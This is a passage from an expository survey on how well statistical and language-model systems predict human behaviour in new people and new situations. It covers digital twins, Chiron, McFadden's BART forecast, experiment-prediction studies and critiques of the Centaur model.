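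The revised paper contains a reply to Peng and colleagues. Simulations given only demographic facts again agreed more often with a generic simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%). But simulations given the interview and survey data agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation only 64%. The two studies used different language models, records and questions, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the different results. The questions probably mattered a lot, because survey answers help predict other answers in the same survey, and the Columbia team had deliberately chosen new topics. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

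### Chiron and its 109 psychological constructs

The systems above mostly use general language models, which may or may not represent anything psychological. Chiron, a model from Peking University, is explicitly designed to represent psychology. Ye, Huo and colleagues built it from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026). Their training and test data include 288,307 person records, made up of questionnaire answers, personal writing, social-media posts and simulated participants in experiments.

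Chiron reads a person's records before it sees any question about them. At the end of the records, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Ye and colleagues scale *h* to a standard length and subtract the average over many people, which leaves a description of how this person's records differ from the usual. They then calculate a score for each of 109 psychological constructs, such as extraversion, anxiety and self-esteem:

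score = a × cos(*h* − μ, *v*) + b

Here μ is the average, and *v* is a direction that the system learns for the construct. The cosine is 1 when the person's difference from the average points in exactly that direction and −1 when it points the opposite way. The numbers a and b adjust the result to the scale of the psychological test.

Training teaches Chiron to match people's construct scores, predict answers the researchers withheld, and reproduce the spread of responses in published experiments. All three objectives change the same underlying network, so learning to measure anxiety, for example, can also affect how Chiron predicts an answer.

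Ye and colleagues tested individual prediction in 29 domains, most of them questionnaires. Chiron predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers correctly, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all with their reasoning switched off. The results look different when divided by what Chiron had trained on:

| Test | Chiron | Best frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| New people, 25 familiar domains | 52.2% | 42.5% |
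| New people, 4 domains held out of prediction training | 39.1% | 37.0% |

In the familiar domains, Chiron had been trained on other people's answers to the same questionnaires, and the frontier models had not. Part of Chiron's ten-point lead may therefore come from response statistics, such as which answers are common on each questionnaire. A system that gives everyone the most common answer would show how large that part is, but the comparison doesn't include one.

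Some of the people may not have been new, either. One of Chiron's largest leads was in detecting low self-esteem in Reddit posts, where it scored 88% and the best frontier model scored 48%. Ye and colleagues split that dataset into training and test sets by post, not by author. If some authors appear in both sets, Chiron's score may be inflated, as happened with the smartphone recordings.

In the held-out domains, Chiron's lead shrinks to about two points. Three of the four questionnaires in these domains also supplied construct scores for the measurement part of Chiron's training, so they were not fully held out. On the fourth, a personality survey called SAPA-2022, Chiron scored 34.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

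### Whether the constructs help Chiron predict

Ye and colleagues argue that the construct training makes Chiron's internal description of a person more stable and more useful for prediction. The natural check is an ablation, which means training a second copy without the construct training and seeing whether it does worse. Ye and colleagues instead wrote records for invented people and changed three questionnaire responses one at a time, to make the person appear steadily more conscientious, for example. Chiron's score for the construct rose together with its predictions for other questions about the same construct, with an average correlation of 0.970.

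This shows that the scores are a good summary of whatever drives the predictions in these simple cases, but not that the scores, or the training behind them, improve the predictions. Both outputs depend on the same three changed responses, so they could agree without either affecting the other, as two thermometers in the same room do. Chiron's results are therefore evidence that a system can predict strangers and describe them in psychological terms at the same time, but whether the psychological terms contribute to the predictions is still an open question.

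### Populations and individuals

Predicting the average answer of new people is little evidence of a system's ability, because a simple average of earlier answers can do it whenever the new people resemble the old. A language model that estimates the average answer to a question without having any responses to it is more impressive. But Peng and colleagues found that their twins' averages were off by 0.352 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. They calculate that this is about the error one would expect from asking ten randomly chosen people, which would be easy enough for many purposes.

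Like the clinic's table, systems that use personal information may predict poorly for a different population. The Columbia twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so their predictions could be poor for a clinic in a low-income neighborhood even if their overall score was good.

Success at predicting individuals is better evidence that a system has learned something about people. The predictions have to be more accurate than guessing the most common answer or the average for the person's group, and they should also correlate with the actual answers across people. The simulations based on interviews and surveys pass the accuracy part of this test, at least on survey questions. They are clearly more than a response table and are human models in the broad sense.

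A system can predict people it has never met without modeling their minds. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, boosted decision trees predicted people's survey answers almost exactly as well as the best simulation that used Claude Opus 5.5 without further training. Such trees learn which answers tend to go together, and they need no variables for what anyone believes or wants. However, they need other people's answers to a question before they can predict a stranger's, whereas a language model can attempt a question that nobody has answered.

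## Predicting reactions to new messages and new situations

Transport planners often have to forecast how people will react to something that doesn't exist yet. In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was getting a new rapid transit system, BART, and planners wanted to know how many commuters would take it to work. A response table would have had an empty cell for BART. In ACCESS (2002), a magazine about transportation research, the economist Daniel McFadden describes how he and his team filled that cell.

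Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which estimate the traffic between two zones of a city from each zone's totals and the distance between them. McFadden explains in ACCESS that such totals leave out individual circumstances, such as whether someone has a car available for a trip. He also found it very hard to learn anything useful about a new rail line from a gravity model. Under the motto "Zones don't travel; people travel," his team modeled individual travelers instead.

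The model was a logit. It gives each option a score, V, which is a weighted sum of features such as travel time and cost, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option *i*) = exp(V*ᵢ*) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

The weights come from choices people have already made. In an invented example, commuters' choices between car and bus in a town fit V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.40 × dollars. The town then plans a train.

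| Option | Minutes | Cost | V | Share before the train | Share with the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $3 | −2.70 | 67% | 45% |
| Bus | 60 | $1 | −3.40 | 33% | 23% |
| Train | 45 | $2 | −3.05 | | 32% |

The model needs no data on the train itself, because it represents the train as 45 minutes and two dollars and already has weights for minutes and dollars.

McFadden's team surveyed Bay Area commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, when BART was running. The test therefore held out a situation, not people. The team's predictions for journeys to work compare with the actual choices as follows:

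| Way of getting to work | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden's was far better, but it was probably partly luck that it came within 0.1 points, since the same model was off by 2.7 points for buses and 4.1 for driving alone. The logit formula also assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of users from every existing one. In the invented town, the car and the bus each lose 32% of their users to the train, but a real train might well take a larger share of the bus's users than of the car's.

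Forecasts of this kind often fail. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes Don Pickrell's 1989 study of the ten federally funded rail projects then operating in the United States. On average, ridership forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65%.

### Degrees of novelty

How new BART was depends on how we describe it. Its name was new on the list of options, but its combination of travel time and cost may have been quite similar to options that commuters already had. Predicting within the range of the training data is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. If the clinic has sent reminders two days and six days ahead, predicting the response to one sent four days ahead is interpolation, and predicting the response to one sent three weeks ahead is extrapolation. The prediction from the earlier two-term regression is somewhere in between, because the regression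 had data on deadlines and on doctors' names but none on the two together.

Messages and tasks rarely fall on a single scale like this, so it helps to have some rougher categories:

| Degree of novelty | Example for a clinic that has tested the £160 reminder |
|---|---|
| Reworded message | The same cost in a different sentence |
| New message of a known kind | A reminder that appeals to fairness |
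| New task | Patients choose between two appointment times |
| New domain | A letter asks people to pay overdue tax |

A response table can't predict reactions even to a reworded message unless somebody decides that both wordings belong in the same cell. A system that compares wordings can do this easily, so success with rewordings is weak evidence that it models people. Predicting reactions to a new message of a known kind requires some link between the content of messages and how people react. A new task changes the kind of reaction to be predicted. For example, attendance rates contain no direct information about which appointment times people prefer. In a new domain, the setting, the stakes and often the people are different as well.

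A situation can also be missing from one part of a system's data but present in another. In one test by Huang and colleagues, a language model sees how someone played several economic games and predicts that person's first move in a different game. The person's record doesn't include that game, but economists have written about such games for decades, and the model has probably read some of that work. The same doubt applies to tests of Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, on tasks outside that training data.

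### When the test is in the training text

Leakage occurs when a system's training includes information that the system should not have during the test. Suppose the clinic asks a language model which of its three reminders will work best, and the model picks the one about the £160. The model may have learned the winner from the paper Hallsworth and colleagues published in 2015, or from one of the many articles about it. If so, it is repeating a response statistic, even though its answer looks like new-situation transfer because the model has no access to the clinic's records.

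Leakage is common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found over-optimistic results caused by leakage in hundreds of machine-learning papers across many fields. The problem is worse for language models because their training text is so large and often includes the sources researchers use to build tests, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Some models have memorized test questions. Xu and colleagues found that a small Qwen model could reproduce every five-token sequence (a token is a word or part of a word) in 223 questions from a well-known set of school math problems.

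One remedy is to test a model on material created after its training ended. Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching to the Test*, did this with the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. They had people label passages by hand and compared how well language models classified older and new text. Some models did worse on the new text. For predictions about people, the equivalent is an experiment whose results were not public when the model's training ended.

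### Headlines that nobody has clicked on

Upworthy, a media site, used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. The archive of these tests is a convenient source of new messages of a familiar kind. *LOLA* (2024), by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, uses the archive to test a system in which a language model predicts each headline's click rate before any visitor has seen it, and a bandit algorithm then learns from actual clicks.

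The clinic could do something similar. Its bandit gave every new text a flat starting curve with a mean of 50%, regardless of its wording. If a language model predicts that 40% of patients will respond to a new invitation, and the manager trusts this as much as results from 20 patients, the curve can start at Beta(8,12) instead. If 30 of the next 100 patients respond, the curve becomes Beta(38,82), with a mean of 32%. The prediction matters most at the start and has little influence once there are many results.

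In the Upworthy tests, the combined system did better than the language model alone and better than two methods that used only experiments. When there were few visitors per headline, the language model alone also did better than both experiment-only methods. A system can therefore learn something about how people will react to a headline from its words, before anyone has seen it.

The clinic's table can't do this, but the novelty is modest because every headline was written for the same site and its readers. A system could do well by learning which phrases tend to attract clicks on Upworthy, and that knowledge might be useless for an appointment reminder. The archive is also public, so a language model may have seen some of it in training.

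### Predicting the results of experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used a much more varied set of situations, drawn from 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans and 119,330 participants in all. In a typical experiment of this kind, each participant reads one randomly chosen message, and then everyone answers the same questions. The message's effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The 70 experiments yielded 469 such effects.

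The researchers described a hypothetical participant to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, showed it one of the messages and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many hypothetical participants and for each message. They then subtracted one group's average simulated answer from another's to get a predicted effect, and compared it with the real one.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones, about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers did. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. This is far higher than the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, but the twins were predicting individuals, which is harder.

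The correlations remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have retrieved their results. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can predict reactions to new situations. GPT-4 may still have benefited from similar experiments that were already public, since many survey experiments are variations on earlier ones.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found similar accuracy in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, and the combined forecasts of 119 human experts at 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, was only 0.07, so training on a great deal of text doesn't automatically produce this ability.

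### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the 70 experiments. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the team, writes that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three new reminders raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a system predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. The manager would choose the right reminder but might spend too much on it.

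If predictions are consistently double the real values, the manager can correct them by halving each one. But nobody can know the right correction for a new kind of situation without running some experiments there.

GPT-4 also did less well on a second set of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many ways of influencing people. Its predictions correlated less strongly with these 606 effects, though about as well as pooled expert forecasts did, so human experts evidently found the effects harder to predict too.

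Predictions also get worse when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulated participants reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average effect of one factor, such as mentioning the £160. There would be an interaction if mentioning it worked only on people who had missed appointments before. Interactions are generally harder to measure in people too, so some of the original findings may have been wrong. But a system that had learned one typical effect for each kind of message would show the same pattern.

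### New people and new studies side by side

The results so far come from different models, people and questions, so they can't show how much accuracy a system loses as situations become less familiar. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset that allows a more direct comparison. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. Each record lists a participant's demographic details, the experimental condition (usually a message or scenario), the question and the answer.

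They scored predictions by accuracy, measured much as in the Columbia twin study, and by Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance is how far the predicted answers would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. It is expressed as a fraction of the answer scale, and lower is better.

The two scores can rank the same systems differently. If a third of people choose 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, a third choose 4 and a third choose 5, a system that always predicts 4 misses by 0.67 of a step on average. A system that picks 3, 4 or 5 at random misses by 0.89 of a step, but its predictions have the right distribution, while the first system's have no spread.

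Kolluri and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on part of the dataset and varied what they held out from test to test. The table shows its scores before and after this training. The last column is the distance for a guess that spreads answers evenly over the scale.

| Held out | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distance before | Distance after | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
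| A quarter of the conditions | 71.0% | 74.2% | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 |
| A quarter of the questions | 71.7% | 71.7% | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| 40 whole studies | 70.3% | 69.1% | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 |

The trained model's distributions were closest to the real ones for new conditions and furthest from them for wholly new studies. Training on other studies still produced a 30% improvement on new studies, which is transfer to new situations. That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because before training the model's distributions were worse than an even guess in all three tests.

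The distance for new conditions, 0.077, looks almost too good, because it is smaller than the 0.090 that the researchers got by comparing new random samples of the real answers with the full set. They suggest that language models may correctly predict how a change of condition affects responses, but not how people answer a question in the first place.

In this test, the model may have scored well without learning much about the conditions, because it had already trained on answers to the same questions under other conditions, and most messages in survey experiments shift answers only slightly. A response table that copied the distribution from another condition in the same study might also score well. The comparison with an even guess can't rule out this explanation. Comparing the model with such a table would show how much it had learned about the conditions.

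To test predictions for new people, Kolluri and colleagues held out half the participants in 170 studies and trained a model on some of the others. The most accurate method taught the model to prefer a participant's real answer to another person's answer to the same question. Training on data from only 10% of participants raised accuracy on the held-out people from 71% to 75%, and more data added little. The researchers think a larger model might have continued to improve. We would also expect this plateau if the model had mainly learned the usual answers to each question, since a modest sample is enough for that.

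On the 40 unseen studies, the same method raised accuracy from 70.3% to 72.6%. So training on human answers improves predictions for new studies, though less than for new people in studies the model was trained on.

### Why a worse predictor can transfer better

A system that predicts best in familiar situations may not predict best in new ones. Machine learning often predicts better than economists' models in areas that economists study, including bargaining, choices under uncertainty, and individuals' future jobs and wages (Liang, 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) asked whether this advantage lasts when the setting changes.

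The researchers took their data from lottery experiments on 44 groups of participants, reported in 14 published papers. A participant might consider a 50% chance of winning $10 and name the sure amount that would be worth just as much, which economists call the certainty equivalent.

One of the economic models they tested was cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat risk. It values a lottery with prizes *z*₁ and *z*₂, where *p* is the probability of *z*₁, as

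*w*(*p*) × *v*(*z*₁) + [1 − *w*(*p*)] × *v*(*z*₂)

The function *v* allows an extra dollar to matter less when the prize is already large, and *w* allows people to give some probabilities too much or too little weight. Four adjustable numbers set the shapes of both curves. The competing models included a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and assumes almost nothing about how people value lotteries. Researchers often call such a model a black box because its rule is too complicated to read.

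When training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the random forest's.

The researchers then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. At the 95th percentile of error, the black boxes' errors were roughly twice as large as the economic models'. The gap grew when the researchers adjusted for some groups being harder to predict than others. The ranges of errors overlapped, so the random forest did not always do worse than prospect theory, but its error was sometimes much higher and rarely much lower.

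A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. One group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on this single answer predicts $3 for every lottery. An economist might instead assume that a prize of *z* dollars is worth *zᵃ* to people, and choose *a* to fit the same answer:

3*ᵃ* = 0.5 × 10*ᵃ*, which gives *a* ≈ 0.58

A second group values the same lottery at $4. Both methods predict $3 and are wrong by a dollar. A third group is offered a different lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery pays at least $10. The economist's formula predicts just under $11.

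The second group in this example consists of new people in an old situation, and the third faces a new situation. The real data show the same contrast. Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single study that used nearly the same 27 lotteries in 30 countries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these groups, the methods' transfer errors were practically indistinguishable. The random forest predicted choices in new countries about as well as prospect theory did, and it did worse mainly when the lotteries changed.

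The variety of the training data mattered too. In three groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities differed. The researchers estimated, using a simple rule fitted to the results, that the random forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's when the training data came from one of these groups, and about 1.4 times otherwise. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap. The random forest seems to do badly mainly when it has to extrapolate, and more varied training data let it interpolate in some of those cases instead.

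This may help explain why language models do so well on new experiments. Their training text covers so many situations that most survey experiments are close to at least one of them. The prospect theory result is also a warning that good transfer can reflect what a system's designers knew as well as what the system learned, since economists built the useful structure into the formula before fitting it to any data.

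Designers can combine a theoretical model with real data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. It predicted the prices of options, a type of financial contract, substantially better than both the economic model and a network trained on real data alone.

### Structure in people, language or published research

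If a system repeatedly predicts reactions to new situations better than simple guesses do, it must be using something that old and new situations have in common. McFadden's model used the way commuters traded off features such as time and cost. The common element is much harder to identify for a language model.

Some of the information a model uses to predict reactions to new messages may come from patterns in language. If reminders with exact figures tend to work better than vague ones, a system can use that pattern without representing a patient who reads the figure and feels responsible. Other information may come from published research. Behavioral scientists have described hundreds of attempts to persuade people, and a model that has read them can guess that a new appeal will do about as well as similar ones did. The unpublished studies show that GPT-4 did not need the results of those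 particular experiments, but they don't rule out that it relied on the results of earlier ones.

The inflated effects would fit this second explanation, because journals tend to favor large and striking results. They would also make sense if simulated participants pay closer attention to every message than real people do. Bickley takes the inflation as a sign that GPT-4's forecasts may reflect sophisticated pattern-matching more than insight into what causes the behavior. That is possible, but people who understand others well can also overestimate how much a message will change other people's behavior, so the size of the errors isn't enough to show whether Bickley is right.

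A more informative test would use a message that resembles successful reminders but is unlikely to improve attendance. The clinic could write, "If you don't come, another patient will take your place, at no cost to the NHS." Like the winning reminder, this text mentions missed appointments and their cost to the health service, but it gives patients little reason to think that staying away does any harm. A system that links any mention of cost with better attendance would predict an improvement, while one that represents what patients would conclude from the message would probably predict no improvement, or even a drop.

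## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur's developers released the model and the experiments they trained it on, so others can change its input and see what it relies on. Several teams have since examined whether it predicts people's behavior from what those people saw and were told, or from a shortcut, which is a regularity that yields correct predictions on a test without the information the person used.

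*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as a first step toward a unified theory of the mind, able to predict behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told The New York Times that Centaur was the first model to do so many tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject" (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*). Other cognitive scientists disagree strongly.

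### The training

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues turned each participant's session into text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, people chose between a lottery with an 80% chance of 4 points and a sure 3 points. In others, they played slot machines, remembered letters or picked the odd one out of three objects.

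Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They left these as they were and added small "adapters" to each layer of the network:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input to the layer, W is the original grid of weights, L₁ and L₂ are thin grids that training adjusts, and α scales the adapters' effect. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while adapters eight numbers wide hold 16,000. Centaur's adapters add 0.15% to Llama's parameters. Training adjusted them so that the model gave higher probability to the keys participants pressed, without scoring its predictions of the rest of the text.

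When Centaur predicts a choice, its input is the whole transcript up to that point, including the participant's own earlier choices. Much of the dispute is about how heavily it relies on those earlier choices.

### Scores on new people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues scored predictions by negative log-likelihood. The score for each choice is the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the option the person picked, with the sign reversed. A probability of 90% scores 0.11, 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.30. The final score is the average over all choices, and lower is better.

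| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because some tasks have more possible answers than others. For scale, a model that always gave the person's actual choice a 60% probability would score 0.51, and one that always gave it 54% would score about 0.61.

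For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for lotteries. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. However, each formula had a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit one set per person.

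Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur without the participant's earlier choices in two of the experiments, one about risky choices and one about whether people prefer a smaller reward now or a larger one later. When Centaur predicted each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models. Its lead in these two experiments therefore came from the participant's earlier choices, the same kind of information that improves the partial-pooling estimate for a clinic patient.

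The remaining rows cover new situations. In the "two-step task", a participant picks a spaceship, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. Psych-101 contains this version, but Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on one that it doesn't contain, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. This change is close to rewording a message, so the situation is only mildly new.

The third-option test used a slot-machine task called Maggie's farm. Psych-101 has no tasks with exactly three machines, but it has some with two and some with more than three, so the test is partly interpolation. Centaur's large lead over the cognitive model is also less impressive than it looks, because the cognitive model did little better than guessing evenly among the three options, which scores 1.10. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a task with two machines. The untuned Llama's 0.62 is a tougher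 comparison, and Centaur clearly beat that too.

The logical reasoning test is the most novel of the three, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept all such studies out of Psych-101. They also tested Centaur on six other new tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic games. It scored better than Llama on all six, though the difference on one could have been due to chance.

In a different kind of test, Centaur took the role of a participant predicting other players' choices in four economic games. Some of those players were people, and others were an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the agent's only 35% of the time, and human participants had shown the same pattern. These games normally offer two choices, so 35% is below chance. This suggests that Centaur predicted the agent's choices as if it were a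 person, although Llama may have already done this before the extra training. The Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure comes only from this test.

### Taking away the instructions

Centaur may be using a shortcut if it predicts people equally well without the task instructions they followed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested for this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. Each line of the transcript describes a tree, then states whether the participant planted it, how many points that earned and how many the other choice would have earned.

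Liu and Ding changed the prompts in three ways:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| A false instruction to always answer J, with the rest intact | 4 of 4 |
| Only the participant's sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that it did significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it must use some of what they removed.

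The first two results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem. Someone who read fifty lines of the garden transcript could work out the task without its instructions. In the false-instruction test, Centaur has to predict a particular participant's choices, and the transcript shows that this participant often pressed a key other than J. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the participant isn't following. The test therefore can't show whether Centaur disregarded the instruction because it failed to understand it or because the transcript contradicted it.

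The result for bare sequences of choices is harder to dismiss, because Xie and Zhu (2025) found a similar one in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In their tests, Centaur beat the cognitive models on some tasks even without a description of the task, and did worse than those models on others when they removed the choice history. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the way people's choices depend on their previous ones.

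In a slot-machine task, someone who has pressed the left machine nine times in the last ten will probably press it again. The person keeps pressing it because it has been paying out, but a system can predict the next press from the previous ones, without any information about payouts. This shortcut works as well for new people as for those in the training data.

### Predicting a choice and producing a whole session

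A model can predict the next choice well and still be a poor account of the behavior. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap without warning.

Suppose a player uses the first machine for 53 rounds, notices the change and uses the second for the remaining 47. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" makes 99 predictions and gets only one wrong. But if the rule plays the game itself, it stays with one machine for all 100 rounds, so it doesn't reproduce how people adapt, which is what the task measures.

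Namazova and colleagues therefore compared Centaur's predictions of people's choices with its behavior when each new prompt contained its own earlier choices instead of a person's. On the reversal task, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's behavior was closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so this part of the study is only indirect evidence about how Centaur differs from humans.

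Their other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, players choose freely between two machines either once or six times. With six choices left, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because what they learn may help them choose better later. Centaur's training included this task, but Centaur did not show the effect when it played. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in this task and explored in a similar way. The two teams measured different things, and only a direct comparison on the same data would settle which account is more accurate.

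The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Players have to discover an unstated rule, such as sorting cards by color, and notice when it changes. A cognitive model designed for this test predicted and reproduced people's behavior better than Centaur did. Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. This is a clear failure on a new experiment, in contrast to the successes that Binz and colleagues report.

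Whether good next-step predictions are enough depends on the use. They are enough for a clinic forecasting whether each patient will attend their next appointment, because it always has the real record up to that day. If the clinic wanted to simulate a year of attendance under a new reminder policy, errors in the simulated record would affect later predictions.

### Tests that people would fail

Psychologists can also look for inputs on which a system does things no person could do. O'Grady (2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*) describes such a test by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. Its training data, Psych-101, includes people's responses on a digit-span task, but Centaur seems not to have learned a limit that holds for much longer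 lists.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that this reflects a general problem. Nothing in Centaur's design imposes the basic limits of human thinking, such as a small short-term memory, so it can behave in wildly implausible ways when someone makes a simple change to an experiment. They also object that Binz and colleagues did not give Centaur severe tests, which it would probably fail if it modeled human thinking incorrectly. An average score over thousands of ordinary choices is not a severe test, because a model can score well without reproducing the specific effects that psychologists use to choose between theories.

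The digit result is strong evidence that Centaur doesn't work like a human mind, but weaker evidence against using it to predict behavior, since hardly anyone needs to predict how people will recall 256 digits. It does show, though, that a good score within an experiment's usual range is little evidence of accurate predictions outside that range.

### Masking what participants saw

One form of ablation is to remove part of a prompt and measure how much worse the predictions become. Oh and Gobet (2026) carried out the most systematic ablation so far in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 instead of using Centaur, and ran the ablations on eight of them. The 14 models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters.

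They divided each prompt into the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the feedback and the history of choices. They then measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed some of these:

retention = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score from guessing evenly among them. Suppose a model scores 0.44 on a task with two options, where guessing scores 0.69. If its score worsens to 0.48 without the instructions, it keeps about 0.84 of its advantage over guessing. A value of zero means that without the instructions the model does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it does worse.

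The averages over 27 experiments were:

| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Only the choice history | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet masked the content by replacing details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" while keeping the layout of each line. The last two prompts also kept a minimal instruction naming the possible responses.

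The small loss in the second row agrees with what Liu and Ding found. The result in the third row is new, and it counts against the idea that these models rely only on earlier choices or on the layout of the text. Oh and Gobet found that choice history was enough on two of the four tasks that Xie and Zhu had used, but it was not enough on average across the 27 experiments. The earlier studies tested too few tasks to support a general conclusion.

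Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds in two experiments. In one, people had picked the odd one out in many unrelated sets of three objects, so the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, people had chosen between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as it should have.

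There are two reasons for caution. The largest model tested is a fifth of Centaur's size, so Centaur itself may use prompts differently. More fundamentally, the models never saw masked prompts during training. A model that only lacked information could still guess evenly, so one that does worse than guessing must be assigning too much probability to wrong answers, perhaps because the masked prompts are so unlike its training data. The result shows that models trained on full prompts depend heavily on the content of those prompts, but not that choice history contains too little information to predict people. Testing that would require training a separate model on choice histories alone.

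Ablations are therefore easier to interpret when the model succeeds than when it fails. If the model still predicts well after researchers remove information from the prompt, that information wasn't necessary. If it predicts poorly, the information may have been essential, or the prompt may just have been too unfamiliar.

### When size matters

In the same study, Oh and Gobet separately tested how well their models transferred to new participants in Psych-101 experiments and to 18 new experiments from Psych-201, a larger collection that Binz and colleagues released in 2026.

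| | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the eight main models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Gain from a Qwen3 model ten times larger | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from a Llama 3 model ten times larger | 0.026 | 0.172 |
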